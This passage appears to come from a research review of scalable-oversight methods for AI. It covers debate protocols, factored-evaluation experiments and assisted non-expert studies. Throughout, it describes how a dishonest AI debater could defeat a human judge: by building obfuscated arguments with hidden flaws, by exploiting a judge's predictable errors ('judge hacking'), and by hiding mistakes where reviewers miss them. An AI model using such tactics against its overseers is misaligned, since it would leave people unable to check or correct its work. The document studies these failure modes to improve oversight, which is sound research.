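But the reply answers the objection only if experts benefit from decomposition because they are good at judging the steps. Experts in experiments usually face tasks they can already judge as a whole, and the benefit may come from that ability instead. If so, they will lose the benefit on a task beyond them and be no better off than laypeople. If it comes from skill at judging steps, it may carry over to such tasks, but then the objection's third premise was already wrong.

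Decomposition also requires experts to remain good at judging steps when a stronger system writes them. This is doubtful if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the model, if an expert catches 90% of flaws on average but only 20% of the kind that remains after training, her score on a five-step answer drops from 69 to 12, even though she knows as much as before.

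Experts may also have done well in the past partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols succeeding. They found that this extra knowledge probably explained part of the evaluators' success.

The reply is most convincing for work that is too large for one expert but consists of familiar steps, such as a huge codebase, and least convincing when the steps use concepts the expert has never seen. Even familiar steps are a problem when there are too many to read.

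### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to avoid reading every step. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks a winner. In the recursive version, the debaters split the disagreement into smaller claims and pursue only one at each stage, until they reach a question the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to defend it, and the critic then disputes a single call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version.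 The judge now only has to check a version number, which takes no understanding of the program.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They argued that with optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But optimal play may require a debater to find an error that no realistic system could find.

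In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build a long argument for a wrong answer that people couldn't easily tell from an honest one. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was. The early branches of the argument didn't show which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except by checking every step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

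A dishonest debater can pick a related claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends the claim by picking another one in the same way. If his answer is wrong, he will probably use several false claims, and false assumptions make it easy to defend a false conclusion. He doesn't need to know which claims are false, so his arguments don't reveal which ones are.

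The honest debater can reply only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 claims even though less than half of it was filled in. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between near certainty and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. This is because a critic who alleges one hidden flaw among 30 steps has to claim only that each step is about 97% likely to be sound, and few judges can tell 97% from 100%.

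Barnes and Christiano also give a cleaner illustration, although they don't think this case would defeat debate. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Standard tests quickly prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

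In these cases someone can judge the whole answer without being able to find the flawed step, which is the reverse of what the objection predicts. The honest debater is competent at the whole task but still can't show the judge where the argument fails. Judging steps well isn't enough either, because a judge who never misjudges a step but has time to check only one of 1,000, picked at random, has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

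Barnes and Christiano think that experts can often be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. They conclude that people can rely on a long argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Later theoretical work has pursued both options.

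### Debate with every step written out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses hidden flaws by requiring a debater to write out all of its reasoning, so the opponent can search the whole text for an error and point to it. In the software example, the program's author would have to document how and why every piece works. The paper's main theorem concerns two debaters with realistic computing power and a judge with much less.

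The theorem treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the judge can question without knowing how it reaches its answers. Under the paper's assumptions, the judge can use a constant number of human answers to verify any computation that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The reasoning may be far too long for anyone to read, but it must be reasoning that careful human analysis, however extensive, could have judged correct.

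So the theorem requires no whole-task competence in the ordinary sense, since nobody has to be able to judge the answer, even in a lifetime. It does require reliable judgments of single steps, and an argument made entirely of steps that people can judge. Experts who rely on intuition and AI systems with concepts that people lack may be unable to supply such an argument. The human answers very few questions, but the debaters must do a lot of work to produce the entire argument, which recursive debate was supposed to avoid.

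### Debate with estimated probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras try to keep the efficiency of recursive debate without requiring anyone to find the hidden flaw. In their prover–estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability it disputes and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim, and the judge's answer decides the last round. The prover receives a larger reward the further off the estimator was, but only if it gets the direction right.

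Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator gives each smaller claim a 99% chance of being true. To score well, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. But it will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which 99% is only one point too low, so it gains almost nothing. Under the old rules, the honest side would have lost because it couldn't find the flaw.

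An honest prover can still win because an estimator that gives bad probabilities must eventually contradict itself or the judge. The rewards grow with each round, so a late success outweighs earlier losses.

The estimator can undermine a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about every step. If it gives each of 30 sound steps a 97% chance of being right and treats them as independent, it gives the whole argument only a 40% chance (0.97 to the power of 30). Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly change the probability of the whole. A long mathematical proof, in which every step is essential, will often fail this test. They also require the honest prover to be able to answer every question in its own decomposition. Without these conditions an honest prover may lose,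 but the main theorem does not need them for safety. A dishonest prover does badly on average even if its argument is unstable and its claims are impossible to check.

If both conditions hold with high enough probability, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium gives a prover that answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the size of the error in the probabilities that an argument must withstand. If ε is 0.05, the prover answers correctly with probability above 80%. This guarantee is an average over questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one.

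Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their theorem's bound on the estimator's size contains an enormous factor, 2^(2q), where *q* is the number of parts at each split. If ε is 0.05, the written proof's length grows as the square of the question's length, and hidden constant factors are set to 1, then *q* is 51,200 and the factor is 2^102,400. A real estimator might be far smaller, since this is an upper bound. But the theorem is better read as a reason to try this kind of debate than as evidence that a practical version would work.

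The main theorem models the human judge as a black box that gives a fixed answer to each question, and it defines the correct answers to the smallest questions as the ones the judge gives. It shows that debate can recover, for most questions, what human judgments would jointly imply, but not whether those judgments are accurate. If people share a mistaken belief about some of the smallest questions, a successful debate will carry that mistake up to the final answer.

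A further result allows for noisy judges by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, which turns a fragile argument into a stable one. Every piece must point to the truth with high probability, whatever the judge concludes about the others. But the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that asking the judge more of the same questions can't establish that they are. Someone has to understand where the evidence comes from. That understanding is close to the knowledge of "how the steps combine" in the objection's third premise. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty with correlated evidence.

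### How fragile can an argument be?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the estimator with a simpler procedure. The prover splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger either shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few parts, in which case the prover loses, or picks a part at random, with probabilities given by a formula. The challenger has to know how the argument fits together, but not which parts are false.

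Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and the prover says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the prover must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one of the papers it relies on at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. But if the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and the same check might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

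Li and colleagues measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. It is 4 when two thirds of the 99 papers support the claim and 50 when only 50 do. If an argument holds only when all *n* of its parts are true, ρ is *n*. One run of the debate catches a wrong answer from the prover with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim.

With three splits and ρ at 4, one run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 190 runs would give a 95% chance. The judge answers at most one small question in each run. If every split had 99 parts, the judge would have to answer 970,299 questions to check all of the smallest ones.

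This result is stronger than the earlier one because it holds for every question, not just on average, and because each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that only puts questions to a human judge needs at least roughly ρ^d questions on such an argument. If every step of the argument is essential, the judge must check nearly all of them. Getting around this limit would require knowing something about how human judgment works beyond the answers people give. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers a method that needs no opposing debater, but according to Li and colleagues it too requires either a computation that still works when some answers are wrong or a special mathematical structure in the judgments.

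In the simple model of checking steps, robust arguments also help fallible evaluators. Suppose an evaluator catches only 30% of flawed steps and raises false alarms on 1% of sound ones. If a wrong answer has one flaw among 20 steps, her discrimination is 24 points. If a wrong answer must have at least five flaws among the 20, it is at least 67 points. Someone with modest skill at checking steps could therefore supervise arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but do badly on a proof of the same length.

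Li and colleagues again assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. They also assume that all parties agree beforehand on a simple rule for combining the parts, and that people can easily verify that the rule is valid for a given split. A layperson can easily understand majority voting among papers, but may have no idea whether a majority of papers *should* settle the matter.

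### How few questions can a judge answer?

If a debate goes well, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. One debater writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other points to an operation that it says is wrong. The judge reads the location, then the operation's output and its two inputs, and checks only that operation. For a computation with *s* operations, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits.

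The paper mentions about 20 bits for a problem with a million bits of input. That is roughly the minimum when every input bit matters, and larger computations can take more. For a trillion operations, the formula gives only 43 bits, and 40 of them only identify where the judge should look.

The result is encouraging for an overworked expert, who faces an information gap, but it is much less informative about a knowledge gap. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge that never errs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters are limited or the debate has to consult human values. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as one.

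Judging a single step keeps errors from compounding over a long answer. In a debate that ends at one randomly chosen step, an evaluator who judges 95% of steps correctly is right 95% of the time.

However, a debater may be able to choose which step the judge evaluates. Suppose a correct computation has a million steps, and the judge would misjudge a fixed 5% of them. A dishonest critic has 50,000 sound steps that the judge would wrongly call flawed. If it can predict one of these, it can point to it and win. A judge who is right 95% of the time on random steps could be wrong almost every time against this critic. Average accuracy on steps, which experiments usually measure, may therefore be a poor predictor of how well someone would judge a debate.

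### When the judge's errors are predictable

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposed a version of debate as a partial remedy. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. One debater argues for a claim and the other tries to refute it. The refuting debater may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all possible questions with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the debater making the claim can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

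This protects against accepting a claim because of a few human mistakes, but it may block many true claims. A commenter on the post pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions. The refuting debater could then mark every relevant question and leave an honest opponent none to use.

A deeper difficulty is that ε depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer toward strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and most of these could fall within that 1%. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions the debaters actually reach, but they would still need to know the right answers. Irving's post assumes a bound on human error either way. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to give some of the questions to larger teams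 with more expertise and time, and compare the answers. This would work only for questions that such a team can answer.

Using several judges could also help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues on "judge hacking", in which dishonest debaters win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Voudouris and colleagues argue that diverse juries could reduce this risk. If three judges each misjudge 5% of steps and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong about only 0.7% of steps. With nine such judges, the figure falls to 0.003%.

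In a computation with a million steps, though, a nine-person jury would still go wrong on about 33 steps, and a critic who knew the jurors well enough could look for one of those steps. Real jurors also share misconceptions, especially if they all lack the same training. Nine laypeople who misunderstand a statistical test in the same way are no harder to fool about it than one.

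## What happened when each judge saw only one part?

Theories of debate assume that a judge can settle one small question without knowing the rest of the argument. Between 2018 and 2021, three projects put people in roughly that position. Participants judged single steps of arguments about movie reviews, worked on programming problems in ten-minute shifts, or rated summaries of short passages from books. The book project had some success and the other two had little.

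None of the projects compared participants by expertise, so they don't show who benefits most from decomposition. They also tested a fairly easy case, because participants mainly lacked text or time, and most could probably have done the whole task with more of both.

### One step of an argument

At first, participants had to choose the small questions as well as answer them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to work out what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two people who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to deceive, proposed rival answers. Both had to quote the review accurately. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question became a new contest with a different judge. In one extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching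 a verdict.

Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had expected people to develop good questioning strategies as they played, but they didn't. It concluded that devising these strategies takes concentrated work and benefits from a background in probability and logic. This hints that choosing the steps takes more skill than judging them, but it is not a measurement.

In January 2020, Ought reported a simpler experiment in which participants judged steps that someone else had written. An employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. In either case, the employee then argued for the claim, using subclaims to support it and quotes to support each subclaim. A second person who had read the review picked out quotes that undermined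 each step.

Each judge saw one step of the resulting tree. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Both groups also saw the rebuttal quotes.

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the combined estimate was above a threshold, and the claim passed only if every step did.

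The experiment also included two simpler versions, one with the claim alone and one with the claim and a few quotes for and against it. The discrimination column is calculated from the counts Ought reports.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% | 8 |
| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% | 28 |
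| One step of a tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% | 38 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data. It looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Even judges who saw only the claim scored 8 points, although they were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims.

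The setting for the full trees also came close to giving each judge a veto. It used the 1st percentile, so a step failed if roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave it was below 23%. Each tree received about 32 judgments on average, so one confident doubter could cause a true claim to fail, and 14 of the 24 true claims did. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the judges accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, a discrimination of only 14 points.

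Some of the signal is probably real. Nine of the false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. If the judgments were unrelated to the truth, a gap that large would appear in about one in 100 experiments, although this calculation doesn't account for the cutoffs being chosen afterwards.

But most of the improvement in the table comes from giving judges some evidence, which isn't decomposition. The test of decomposition is whether splitting the argument into subclaims helps judges more than a few quotes alone. Judges got 33 of 51 claims right with the quotes and 34 of 49 with the trees, and Ought reports no significant difference. Some judges who used the trees also saw more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400.

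### Missing context, weak arguments or lack of skill?

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed and the 12 true ones that failed. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The characters were actually immature adults, and one was a college graduate, according to the review. But the clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short rebuttal, so a judge who saw only the quotes had little chance of noticing the error. In the simple model of checking steps, this lowers *v*, the probability that a flaw appears in a listed step.

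Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film made political statements, that it criticized Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them said that the reviewer was excited about the *politics*, and the reviewer cared instead about the film's artistic view of history. Judges missed this gap, though noticing it took careful reading but no knowledge of film or China. The person writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes.

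Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. Ought also blames overly complex steps for eight of the nine, so poor judging and poor decomposition are hard to separate. Ought suggests letting people write rebuttals in their own words, which might have exposed the gap in the argument about China.

Weak arguments explain more of the true claims that failed. The people who wrote the claims and trees made mistakes that contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures. In six, the evidence was indirect. One reviewer's approval was clear from a whole paragraph about the indignities the heroine suffers, but no single sentence in that paragraph reveals much about the film's quality. Larger trees might help with this, but they would also give judges more chances to reject a sound step.

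Lack of skill may have played a larger part than these cases show. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims. Ought suspects the judges found the task unclear. Some judges may also have been better at it than others. The people who wrote the trees recorded their own estimate for each subclaim, so the data could show whether some judges consistently came closer to those estimates, but the published analysis doesn't compare judges this way.

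A cleaner experiment would also have shown some judges the whole tree and others the whole review. If judges did much better with the review, missing context would be the main problem. If they still made the same mistakes, the more likely causes would be the judges' skill or the claims themselves.

The claims were not a fair sample either, because the same employee wrote each claim and the argument for it, with instructions to choose claims that suited a small tree. The researcher Wei Dai commented on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find any later ones. Ought moved on to building research tools. It later explained that when an experiment failed, it had been hard to tell whether the task was too complicated or the mechanism didn't work.

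### Ten minutes each

An earlier experiment limited people's time instead of what they could see. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a game that 103 volunteer programmers played from September to November 2018. Players needed both mathematical insight and working code to solve the problems. A simple one was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem.

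The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the roughly 20 to 90 minutes a single player would have needed. The relay solved few problems for the time spent, but that time was spread very unevenly. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, and may have gone unsolved only because too few players turned up.

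Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone. They didn't run a rigorous comparison, and players might have developed better strategies with practice. One of the organizers added in a comment under the write-up that the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code survived to the end. The later players together had hours, and each could see the line, but none had enough time to understand both the problem and the program, which finding a bug often requires. This case matters for oversight because the players failed to catch an error, whereas most of the relay tested whether people could produce an answer. Ought had switched from producing answers to evaluating them in 2019, partly because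 evaluation is often easier.

Some tasks did fit into ten minutes. One player recalled writing a fast test for prime numbers, which was useful and required no understanding of the larger problem. On other turns, the same player opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent the whole time reading. In one solved problem, players quickly built on each other's work to reach the answer. But another account, which a participant gave the alignment researcher John Wentworth, was that the notes were mostly useless until someone, usually the same person, ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If that account is right, at least some of the successes came from one strong player rather than from decomposition.

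### Books that the raters never read

OpenAI used decomposition for its original purpose, to train a model. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then combined 10 to 13 of these summaries into one that covered more of the book, and so on until it had a single summary of the whole book. Paid raters wrote example summaries at various levels and chose between pairs of the model's summaries.

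The raters compared each summary only with its direct input, which was either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they didn't have to know the book. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, more than 50 times as long in total as one of the small tasks.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The result was impressive for a 2021 model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and it's the best evidence from this period that people can usefully train a model on work they haven't seen in full.

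The full summaries nevertheless scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks. A summary can be faithful to its input and still be wrong about the book, because the input may already contain a mistake. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and called it a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage could easily accept that, and everyone higher up would then work from a mistaken summary.

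Decomposition can also lose information even when no rater makes a mistake on their own part. A novel may build love or resentment through dozens of details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Every rater could then rightly approve a chapter summary that left them out, and the final summary of the book would miss a main theme.

Human feedback on how to combine the parts seems to have added little. Training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary worked about as well as training on the whole tree. Raters also agreed less with each other when the summaries they had to combine were incoherent. Wu and colleagues don't know why the extra training didn't help, and they couldn't rule out a bug in their code.

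Readers of the books may have given low scores because the model wrote badly, even if the raters had correctly picked the better of two poor summaries every time. Nobody asked both groups to compare the same summaries, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test the raters' judgment. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors, but they decided against it because the model's context was short and raters would have had more work.

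Later research supports a version of that suggestion. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that models generally produced more faithful summaries when they could see supporting passages from the source while merging summaries. How the task is decomposed also matters. In *BooookScore* (2023), proofreaders marked 353 coherence errors in GPT-4's book summaries when the model merged summaries of separate chunks, and 840 when it kept updating one running summary. The proofreaders did not check whether the summaries were accurate.

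In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people to check summaries of recent books they had already read. The 14 readers examined 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books and judged roughly 70% to 90% of them faithful, depending on the model that wrote the summary. Smaller chunks weren't obviously worse, since GPT-4 with chunks of 2,048 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo with chunks of 100,000 both scored about 78%.

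Half of the false claims had to be refuted by indirect reasoning rather than by a passage that plainly contradicted them. One reader could tell immediately whether an abstract claim was true, such as that a book grapples with the scars of colonialism, but struggled to find a quote that proved it. Another said the right citation for a claim about style or intent would be the whole book. These readers could judge claims about the book as a whole but couldn't easily break their judgment into steps for someone else to check. An AI judge also relied on context, and did better with the entire book than with the short quotes that readers had selected as evidence.

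Decomposition did better in other studies of AI systems. According to *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), weak models that read separate chunks often beat a stronger model that reads everything at once, provided the text is long enough and the task doesn't depend heavily on links between chunks. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) had AI judges rate novels. The judges agreed more with human readers when they scored each chapter and averaged the scores than when they revised a running verdict.

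Having the whole text doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), AI judges often preferred summaries of *Hamlet* and *Ulysses* that models wrote from memory to summaries the models wrote when given the full text. These findings all concern AI readers with limited attention, so they're only loose evidence about people.

### Does someone have to understand the whole?

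In August 2022 Wentworth argued that the relay's failure was predictable, though he called his post a rant and said his considered views were kinder. He thinks people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems and that anyone who has worked at a medium-sized company has seen this. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract. Likewise, he found that a product designer who can code does far better than a designer and an engineer who have to explain things to each other.

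A commenter who had worked on engineering teams explained why this happens. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they talk constantly and end up with overlapping knowledge of the project. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a laser specialist who sees only the laser won't think of it. With 100 people who each have a tenth of the time, the project collapses.

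Others objected that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth replied that a group of 100 also works 100 times as many hours. The test for decomposition is whether the group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the thinking. He accepted that splitting up the work succeeds in production lines and competitive markets. But he claims that some problems can't be split this way, and that a plan to solve alignment by splitting every problem into smaller ones could fail because of a single exception.

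That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to do all of alignment research by decomposition, but it is a weaker objection to using decomposition for oversight. An evaluator who can check some answers by their parts, and who knows which ones she can't check, is better off than one who can check none. The contract example also sets too high a standard for oversight. The owner needs only to avoid signing a bad contract, not to get one as good as a legal expert would, and a few well-chosen questions to her lawyer may be enough for that. But this assumes that the lawyer answers honestly and that she knows which questions to ask.

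Another reply was that copies of one AI model would differ from office workers. They could share a goal, which would remove much of the politics, and developers could work out a good way of cooperating once and use it for every copy. There could also be far more of them, since 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organization of 2^100 workers. Wentworth found the point about cooperation persuasive but doubted that size would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that in a huge tree, the most persuasive answers would travel furthest up, even if every worker was trying to help.

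The person who gave this reply had also predicted, before anyone played, that ten-minute turns would make a hard relay problem nearly impossible. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. If he's right, the relay is better evidence about very short turns than about decomposition in general. An experiment that varied the turn length could test this.

Production lines and markets are weaker precedents than they look. An assembly-line worker can fit a door without understanding the car, but engineers who understood the car designed the line. A market needs no such designer, but it needs buyers who notice when a product fails. A person checking an AI's argument in parts may have neither advantage if the AI chose the parts and nobody can tell from the result whether the conclusion was right.

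## How close did assisted non-experts come to experts?

The projects from 2018 to 2021 divided a task among many people. Later experiments gave the whole question to one person, with help from a chatbot or from two debaters arguing for opposite answers, and got much better results. In the most successful experiment, people who had never seen a story answered 88% of hard questions about it correctly. People who have read the story get about 89% right.

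This is the strongest evidence against the objection, but only partly answers it. The "experts" were online workers who had read the story, and the "non-experts" were mostly capable readers who hadn't. Only one task, a set of exam questions, required knowledge that many participants lacked. On that task, help closed about half of the gap.

### Measuring the gap

One way to compare these experiments is to calculate the share of the gap that help closed:

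(assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

If non-experts score 50% alone and 80% with help, and experts score 90%, then help closed 30 points of the 40-point gap, or 75%. This share is negative when non-experts do worse with help than alone.

When experts are only slightly more accurate than unaided non-experts, the share of the gap that assistance closes is very sensitive to the experts' score. Suppose assistance raises non-experts' accuracy from 85% to 88%. That closes 60% of the gap if experts score 90%, but only 43% if they score 92%.

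### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks. Everyone answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. Participants could ask the chatbot anything, and could restart the conversation if they suspected it was sticking to an earlier mistake. They learned the right answer after each question.

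| Task | Unaided | Model alone | Assisted | Expert | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, individuals | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90% | 55% |
| MMLU, combined votes | 66.0% | 65.6% | 78.0% | 90% | 50% |
| QuALITY, individuals | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |
| QuALITY, combined votes | 50.0% | 66.9% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 83% |

The model's scores are its best across several prompting methods. When the researchers simply asked it the questions, it got 57.2% on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY. The combined votes pool the participants' answers and give more weight to confident ones.

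The MMLU shares are rough. Nobody had measured how experts do on the whole exam set, so the 90% is a guess from the MMLU paper about what a committee of experts would score. The 12-point gain in the combined votes also has a standard error of about 6 points, because each condition had only 100 questions.

Assisted participants beat the chatbot by about 10 points on both tasks, so they weren't just copying it, whereas the fact-checkers in He and colleagues' experiment barely did better than copying. One possible reason is that the participants and the chatbot knew different things. On MMLU, each scored 57.2% alone, and together they scored 75.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 82% of the time. On QuALITY, they scored 76.8% together, and the same calculation gives 79%.

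So a participant could have got results like these by noticing who seemed more confident, without finding any flaw in the chatbot's reasoning. Recchia and colleagues also attributed part of the success to what participants already knew.

The transcripts do show some real checking, though. One question described a deed that allowed only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and asked what kind of legal provision this was. The participant asked the chatbot to define "negative covenant" and each of the other three options. The chatbot defined a negative covenant as a promise not to do something. A person without legal training can see that a limit on building fits that definition, but the participant had to trust the chatbot that the definition was correct.

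Participants decomposed the questions without being told to. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time, so that the chatbot's previous answer couldn't bias the next one. Participants also learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

Assisted non-experts also trusted the model too much. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. On QuALITY, it reached that confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

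### Two participants who didn't need help

The results cover only four of the five participants on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person who scored 84% on MMLU without help, where the others averaged 57%, and another who scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Both had beaten the chatbot. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading.

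The exclusions make sense for sandwiching, but with them the experiment can't test for expertise-dependent benefit, because the two excluded people had the most whole-task competence and their assisted scores don't appear in the results.

Including them would not have settled the matter either, because of the ceiling effect. Even with a perfect assisted score, they would have gained only 16 points on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY, less than the 18 and 28 points the others gained on average.

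The speed-reader scored within five points of the expert figure on a task where everyone had the story but only five minutes per question. This suggests that the other participants mainly needed more time.

### Who were the experts?

The expert figure for QuALITY comes from Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), who made the dataset. They hired writers to read stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens and write difficult questions about them. Online workers then answered the questions with no time limit. Other workers had the text for only 40 seconds, plus five more to choose an answer. The questions that most of these hurried workers got wrong form a "hard" subset, which makes up half of the dataset.

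To estimate human accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new workers and took the majority vote of three people on each. The majority answer was correct on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The workers were ordinary readers who had passed a screening test and had time to read the story.

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the participants' combined vote closed 83% of the gap, while an average individual closed 63%. The combined vote is the fairest comparison because the expert figure is also a vote.

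### Two debate experiments that found no benefit

Researchers also used QuALITY to test debate, at first without success. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to each question and picked up to three quotes to support each. The judges were 194 online workers who had the whole story but only 90 seconds to use it. Some got only the story, some also got the quotes, and some got both the quotes and the arguments.

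With the story alone, judges were right about 67% of the time. Quotes raised this to 73%, but when judges saw the arguments too, it was only about 71%. (These are estimates, because Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions and don't give their exact sizes.)

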